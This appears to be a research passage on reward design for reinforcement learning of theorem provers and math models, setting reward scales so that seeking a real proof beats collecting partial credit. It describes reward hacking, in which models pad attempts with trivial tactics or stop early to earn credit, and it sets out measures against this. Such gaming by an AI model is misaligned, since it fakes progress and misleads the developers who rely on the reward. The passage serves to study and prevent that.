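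This evidence about all-fail groups weakens the main reason for adding partial credit, but it doesn't test whether the model shifts to programs that pass the easy tests when p is below p*. The outcome is also milder than Wang's collapse, where the updates from failed groups all pushed toward predictable behavior. A prover might be closer to Wang's case, because stopping after a few harmless tactics is a single habit that would earn credit on almost every theorem. Code is also safer because the developer fixes the tests in advance, so the credit can never exceed 1, whereas a prover can keep creating subgoals.

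### Rewarding the correct beginning of a failed solution

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, studied a form of partial credit very close to a reward for valid tactics. Their models solve mathematics problems in ordinary language. A second model looks for the first wrong step in each failed solution, and everything before that step counts as the good prefix.

The researchers first checked whether the correct beginnings of failed solutions are worth keeping. Among 3,000 incorrect solutions collected during training, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct prefix made up 34% of the steps on average. They then sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 competition problems, cut the failed ones off before the first error, and sampled 32 continuations from each correct prefix. The continuations included at least one correct solution to each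 of eight problems that the model had failed on all 32 original attempts.

The second check is less convincing than it seems, because the prefixes also gave the model many more attempts. With 32 continuations of each of 32 failed solutions, the model gets up to 1,024 new attempts at a problem. If each attempt from scratch had a 0.2% chance of success, the first 32 would all fail 94% of the time, but 1,024 more would include at least one success 87% of the time. More sampling alone might therefore have solved some of the eight problems.

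In training, a correct solution earns 1. In an incorrect one, each token up to the end of the good prefix, or up to some earlier point within it, earns α, a number between 0 and 1, and later tokens earn nothing. The algorithm subtracts the group's average and does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose α = 0.5 and every attempt in an all-fail group goes wrong 34% of the way through. The average is then 0.17, so tokens in the good prefix have an advantage of +0.33 and later tokens have −0.17. Han and colleagues chose their settings to avoid this kind of positive advantage in failed attempts.

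How likely does success have to be under this reward? The whole attempt earns α once, however long its good prefix is. A policy that writes one safe step and then gives up earns α every time, so A = α. If 88% of serious failures also contain a correct step, then f = 0.88α, and

p* = 0.12α / (1 − 0.88α)

The value of p* is 0.03 for α = 0.2, 0.11 for α = 0.5 and 0.52 for α = 0.9. A moderate α leaves little incentive to give up, because most failed attempts at a full solution earn partial credit anyway. If only flawless unfinished attempts earned it, f would be 0 and p* would equal α.

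Liu and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and tested them on competition and other mathematics problems. They report that their method consistently did better than a reward for correct answers alone, both with a single attempt and with several. It also did better than two earlier methods that combine the step scores into one reward for the whole solution. The share of correct answers should have fallen if the models had settled for safe beginnings. Instead, the models given partial credit for failures produced more correct answers, as the argument predicts when the forgone credit is small.

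They also prove that such credit can greatly reduce the number of samples a learner needs on hard problems. In their simplified setting, a solution is a path through a tree with H layers of steps, and very few paths are correct. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a learner needs at least about 2ᴴ / H samples in expectation if it is rewarded only at the end, and at most about H if it gets credit for correct prefixes. At H = 20, that is roughly 52,000 compared with 20. Intuitively, a learner that finds out where each attempt went wrong can get the first step right, then the second, and so on, while one rewarded only at the end has to guess the entire path.

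For a prover, Lean could replace the second model and would locate the first faulty tactic more reliably. But Lean would also count all the useless substitutions in the failed Olympiad attempt that Kim and Yun describe as part of a correct prefix. The theorem's speedup depends on the learner being able to use correct prefixes to identify which branches lead to a solution. If a prover can add another proof of 1 = 1 at any point, Lean will accept that branch at every layer, and the credit won't help the learner distinguish it from the path to the proof.

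## How can a reward scale be chosen for a given set of theorems?

A developer who pays for valid tactics has to make R large enough that trying to finish a theorem pays more than filling the attempt with proofs of 1 = 1. The minimum, as before, is:

R > (A − f) / p + f − s

The developer can estimate every quantity on the right-hand side before the main training run. The result is useful only if the training algorithm preserves the relative sizes of rewards, for example by subtracting the group's average without dividing by its standard deviation.

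### Measuring p, f, s and A

A few attempts at one theorem are too few to estimate a small p accurately, so it is better to sort the theorems into difficulty bands and pool the attempts within each band. For example, if a band has 200 theorems with eight attempts at each, and 32 of the 1,600 attempts succeed, the estimated average p is 0.02. The standard error is at most 0.0035, so the band's true average probably lies between 0.013 and 0.027.

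The estimate of p should come from fresh attempts rather than those used to sort the theorems into bands. A theorem with p = 0.05 has about a two in three chance of failing all eight sorting attempts and landing in the lowest band, and reusing those attempts would then give an estimate of zero. The estimate should also count only attempts that try to finish the proof. If a third of the attempts stop early, including them makes the estimate a third too low.

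The same attempts give f, the average partial credit of the failures, and s, the average partial credit of the accepted proofs. Both can differ between bands, since attempts at harder theorems may go wrong sooner.

A is harder to estimate because it is the credit earned by the best credit-collecting behavior that training might find, which the untrained model may never have shown. One approach is to write such attempts by hand, including a script that fills the whole step budget with trivial facts, and measure the credit they earn. Hu and colleagues did this with their 14 gaming strategies. They also required each part of the reward to fall when they damaged the work it scores. A reward for valid tactics would fail that test, because replacing every useful tactic in a script with a trivial one leaves the reward unchanged.

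The developer can also train a copy of the model briefly with R = 0. The copy learns whatever earns the most partial credit, and its average return at the end is an estimate of A. Both methods can underestimate A, because a longer run might find a way to earn more partial credit.

### A worked design

Suppose the developer pays 0.01 for each valid tactic, with H = 100 and p = 0.02. A policy that fills the budget with harmless tactics earns A = 1.0. Proof-seeking attempts earn an average of 0.4 whether or not they succeed, so f = s = 0.4 and

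R > (1.0 − 0.4) / 0.02 = 30

The policies tie at exactly 30, since 0.4 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.0. If p is 0.013, the low end of the estimate, the threshold rises to about 46. To be safe, a developer might therefore choose 60.

Now suppose the developer caps the total credit at 0.25 by paying 0.25 times the share of the budget filled with valid tactics. Harmless tactics earn 0.25, and the proof-seeking attempts earn 0.1:

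R > (0.25 − 0.1) / 0.02 = 7.5

The required R has fallen by a factor of four only because all the credit has shrunk by the same factor, so the updates are just as noisy relative to the difference between the policies. By the rough test used earlier, in which the lead has to reach twice its standard error, R = 60 in the original design and R = 15 in the capped one both need about 780 proof-seeking attempts.

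The cap helps when the developer raises H, and it helps more if the developer keeps giving 0.01 per valid tactic but stops after the 25th. The table assumes that half of the proof-seeking attempts contain 10 valid tactics and half contain 70, and that a larger budget changes neither the attempts nor p.

| Credit rule | R needed, H = 100 | R needed, H = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per valid tactic | 30 | 80 |
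| 0.25 × share of budget filled | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 per valid tactic, up to 25 tactics | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Under the last rule, the longer proof attempts earn the full 0.25, as much as an attempt full of padding. The average proof attempt therefore earns 0.175, which halves the forgone credit from 0.15 to 0.075. With R = 15, proof-seeking's lead reaches twice its standard error after about 350 attempts instead of 780. However, the reward no longer distinguishes a failure with 30 valid tactics from one with 90.

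### One R for several bands

A real training set needs this calculation for each band. The constructed example below uses a reward of 0.25 times the share of the budget filled, so A = 0.25 throughout, and again assumes s = f.

| Band | p | f | R needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Hard | 0.02 | 0.10 | 7.5 |
| Nearly hopeless | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 400 |

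An R of 10 covers the first three bands. Raising it to 400 to cover the last band, where the model succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, would make updates from accepted proofs 40 times larger in every band. The developer could instead set R separately for each band. Wu and colleagues used a simple version of this approach when they gave TacticZero larger rewards for theorems it seldom proved.

A band's average p can hide differences between its theorems. If half of the hard theorems have p = 0.035 and the other half have p = 0.005, the average is 0.02. The harder half needs an R of 30, and if R is lower, a model that can recognize those theorems has an incentive to stop trying to prove them.

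The formula also compares only two policies. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) impose a much stricter requirement, that the desired action in every state must beat every alternative by at least a margin δ. They use a linear program, a standard method for optimizing under many constraints, to choose rewards between −1 and 1 that make δ as large as possible.

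The method was tested on a small grid with a goal, a patch of lava and moves that sometimes slip sideways. The textbook rewards are −0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. One solution of the program set these to −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1, respectively. Over 100,000 steps, the learner preferred the right action 88,364 times with these rewards and 83,666 times with the textbook ones, although both sets have the same optimal policy.

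The program needs to know the right action in every state, which for a theorem would mean already having a proof. But a developer can borrow the margin:

R = (A − f + δ) / p + f − s

With δ = 0.05, the capped design needs R = 10 instead of 7.5.

### Changing something other than R

The next table compares other changes, starting from the capped design with H = 100 and p = 0.02.

| Change | What it affects | R needed | Main cost |
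|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.5 | Rare, large rewards make updates noisy |
| Pay for the final state | A no longer rises with each valid tactic | 2.3 | Needs a measure of real progress |
| Charge 0.01 per tactic and give no credit | A falls to about 0, but f falls below it | 19.5 | Incentive to stop early |
| Rank by proof first, credit second | Forgone credit, in groups that contain a proof | 6.9 | Little effect when most groups fail |
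| Remove theorems with p below 0.1 | The lowest p that R has to cover | 1.5 | No practice on the hardest theorems |

The figure for rewarding the final state assumes that a progress score has a weight of 0.25, that a credit-collecting policy can reliably reach a score of 0.5 and stop, and that failed proof attempts end at 0.3 on average. Then A = 0.125, f = 0.075 and s = 0.25. Harmless tactics receive no reward here because they leave the theorem no closer to a proof.

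That requires a score that reflects the difference. Hu and colleagues compare an attempt's final files with a known correct result, so two attempts that reach the same files by different routes get the same reward. Similarly, a developer with a known proof of a theorem could reward the model for each of the proof's lemmas that it establishes. But another correct proof might use none of those lemmas, and an attempt that came close to finding it would get no reward.

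One option is to keep the reward for every failed attempt at or below zero, so the model can't accumulate credit by adding steps. Sowerby and colleagues' program selected rewards like this for a row of 60 positions with the goal at one end. When each position could have its own reward, all the rewards before the goal were negative, which kept the agent from preferring them to the goal. They also cite an older result that penalizing each step can make learning much faster than rewarding only the goal. With the penalty, a learner whose estimates all start at zero lowers its estimate of each action it tries, so it moves on to new ones.

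In that row, the penalties stop only when the prover reaches the goal, but a real prover can also give up. At 0.01 per tactic, a policy that writes one tactic and stops loses 0.01, while a proof-seeking attempt of 40 tactics loses 0.4. R must then exceed 0.39 / 0.02 = 19.5, which is more than in the capped design. This is a practical concern because the length penalty in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* was based on a real search agent whose answers shrank from about 24 characters to 7 under a hand-tuned reward.

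Kim and Yun don't add up their tactic scores, so a long failed proof attempt doesn't accumulate a large penalty. They report that their fixed scores were somewhat sensitive to the model and dataset, so −0.05 and −0.1 may not work elsewhere.

**Ranking by proof first** uses partial credit only when no attempt in a group succeeds. The algorithm then compares the attempts by their credit. If any attempt succeeds, the algorithm ignores partial credit and treats all the failures alike, so no amount of credit can outweigh a proof in the same group.

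Most of the competition happens in groups without a proof, however. Suppose four of eight attempts seek a proof, the other four collect credit, and the algorithm subtracts only the average. On average, the updates favor proof-seeking if

R > (A − f)(1 − p)⁴ / p

The factor (1 − p)⁴ is the probability that all four proof-seeking attempts fail. At p = 0.02 it is 0.92, so the required R falls only from 7.5 to 6.9. With 64 attempts per group, half of them seeking a proof, the required R falls to 3.9. Ranking by proof first therefore helps mainly when groups are large or the theorems are fairly easy.

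**Removing hard theorems** lowers the required R without changing the reward, but the model no longer practices on those theorems. A developer can do something similar during training by discarding all-fail groups and sampling new ones, which takes more computing time. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* reports the effects of such filtering in a standard training program, on school mathematics with a length penalty. When the filter checked whether answers were correct, the program needed a second batch of attempts in 29 of 40 training steps, and accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.3%. When the filter checked the total reward instead, the program never needed a second batch, and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0%. Each result comes from one run.

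Hard theorems would require more sampling. At p = 0.02 and eight attempts per group, only 15% of groups contain a proof, so the developer would have to generate almost seven groups for each one used.

Raising p may be better than discarding the theorems. For problems that no attempt solves, Ji and colleagues suggest putting subgoals or part of a proof in the prompt and having the model finish the proof. If half of a proof raised p from 0.02 to 0.2, the required R would fall from 7.5 to 0.75. But the developer must already have the partial proof, and the model still has to learn to prove the theorem without it.

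Ji and colleagues also let their provers revise a script once after seeing Lean's error messages. Within 32 attempts at each miniF2F problem, one prover solved 64.7% with its first scripts and 68.4% after revision. The other improved from 75.4% to 76.6%. Revision raises p without needing a known proof, but it takes more computing time per attempt.

Three other schemes remove terms from the formula altogether:

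- Paying partial credit only on accepted proofs removes A − f.
- Paying for differences in potential, with the final potential set to zero, removes A, f and s when γ = 1.
- Phasing the credit out removes A, f and s by the end of training, although the model may have stopped attempting proofs by then.

### Can credit be harmless and still help?

Credit small enough to be harmless can still help, because the harm and the help depend on different quantities. The harm comes from forgone credit, while the model learns which failed attempts were better from the differences in credit among them.

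Suppose failed proof attempts earn between 0 and 0.2, with an average of 0.1, under each of two rules. The first rule rewards valid tactics, so padding earns 0.25 and the forgone credit is 0.15. The second rewards real progress, so padding earns nothing and the forgone credit is −0.1. Both rules spread the scores of failed attempts equally widely, but under the second, any positive R makes proof-seeking better than padding.

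A policy could still earn up to 0.2 in partial credit for real progress and then stop, but to do that reliably, it must have learned a useful part of the proof. If later errors don't cancel that credit, trying to finish the proof can't lower the policy's reward, and any chance of success raises its expected reward.

Sowerby and colleagues show that the pattern of credit matters as well as its size. In their row of 60 positions, every third position was a subgoal. With a reward of −0.7 at each subgoal and −1 elsewhere, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoal rewards. When subgoals nearer the goal earned higher rewards, it learned significantly faster. The environments were tiny and the learning algorithm was simple, but the results show that badly chosen credit can slow learning even when the optimal policy is correct.

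The objection is stronger for rewards that a model can earn without getting closer to a proof, such as a reward for valid tactics. Shrinking such a reward reduces both its harm and its guidance. The prediction reward that Wang tested never measurably improved the final results, even when it did no harm.

### Guidance outside the reward

Another answer to the objection is to let partial credit influence what the model tries without making it part of the final objective. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) use potential-based credit but keep the potential of the final state, so failed attempts can still earn different amounts. To recover the original optimal policy, they use two learners. The first receives the extra credit and chooses the actions. The second learns from the same attempts but only from the original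 reward, and its policy is the final result. They prove that the second learner converges to the optimal policy as experience grows. The proof requires that the algorithm be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions another policy chose, and that the first learner keep giving every action some chance.

For a prover, one model could explore with partial credit while a second trained on the proofs the kernel accepts. The second model's objective would then not include A, f or s. The guarantee doesn't apply to GRPO, which learns mainly from the model's own recent attempts. Also, if the exploring model settles into harmless tactics, it will find almost no proofs for the second model to learn from.

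Wang separated the two differently, training the model to predict its next observation as a side exercise instead of rewarding correct predictions. On ALFWorld, this didn't harm the 4-billion-parameter model, which completed 68.6% of tasks in one comparison, but models trained on meaningless targets, such as shuffled observations or random words, averaged 78.8%. The extra training seems to have helped for reasons unrelated to what the model was predicting. The 8-billion-parameter model collapsed in two of three runs with the correct targets. Taking a signal out of the reward therefore doesn't make the signal safe or show that its content is useful.

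### Checking the scale during training

The measurements become outdated as the model learns. Practice can raise p, and the model can discover a better way to collect partial credit, which raises A. A developer can track the number of accepted proofs in each band alongside the average partial credit for failed attempts. If partial credit rises while the number of accepted proofs falls, the model may be shifting toward collecting partial credit. The overall success rate may not show this if the easy bands are still improving.

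The share of all-fail groups is also useful to track, because it rose before the success rate reached zero in the two runs where Wang measured it live. Wang also built a warning rule based on the idea that an extra reward is dangerous while it still varies within groups and accounts for most of the differences in advantage. On three held-out collapses, the rule gave 13 to 73 training steps of warning, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs.

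Early warning matters because none of the remedies Wang tried after a collapse restored the model. If the proof count in a band starts to fall, the developer can return to a saved copy from before the decline, measure p, f, s and A again, and recalculate R.
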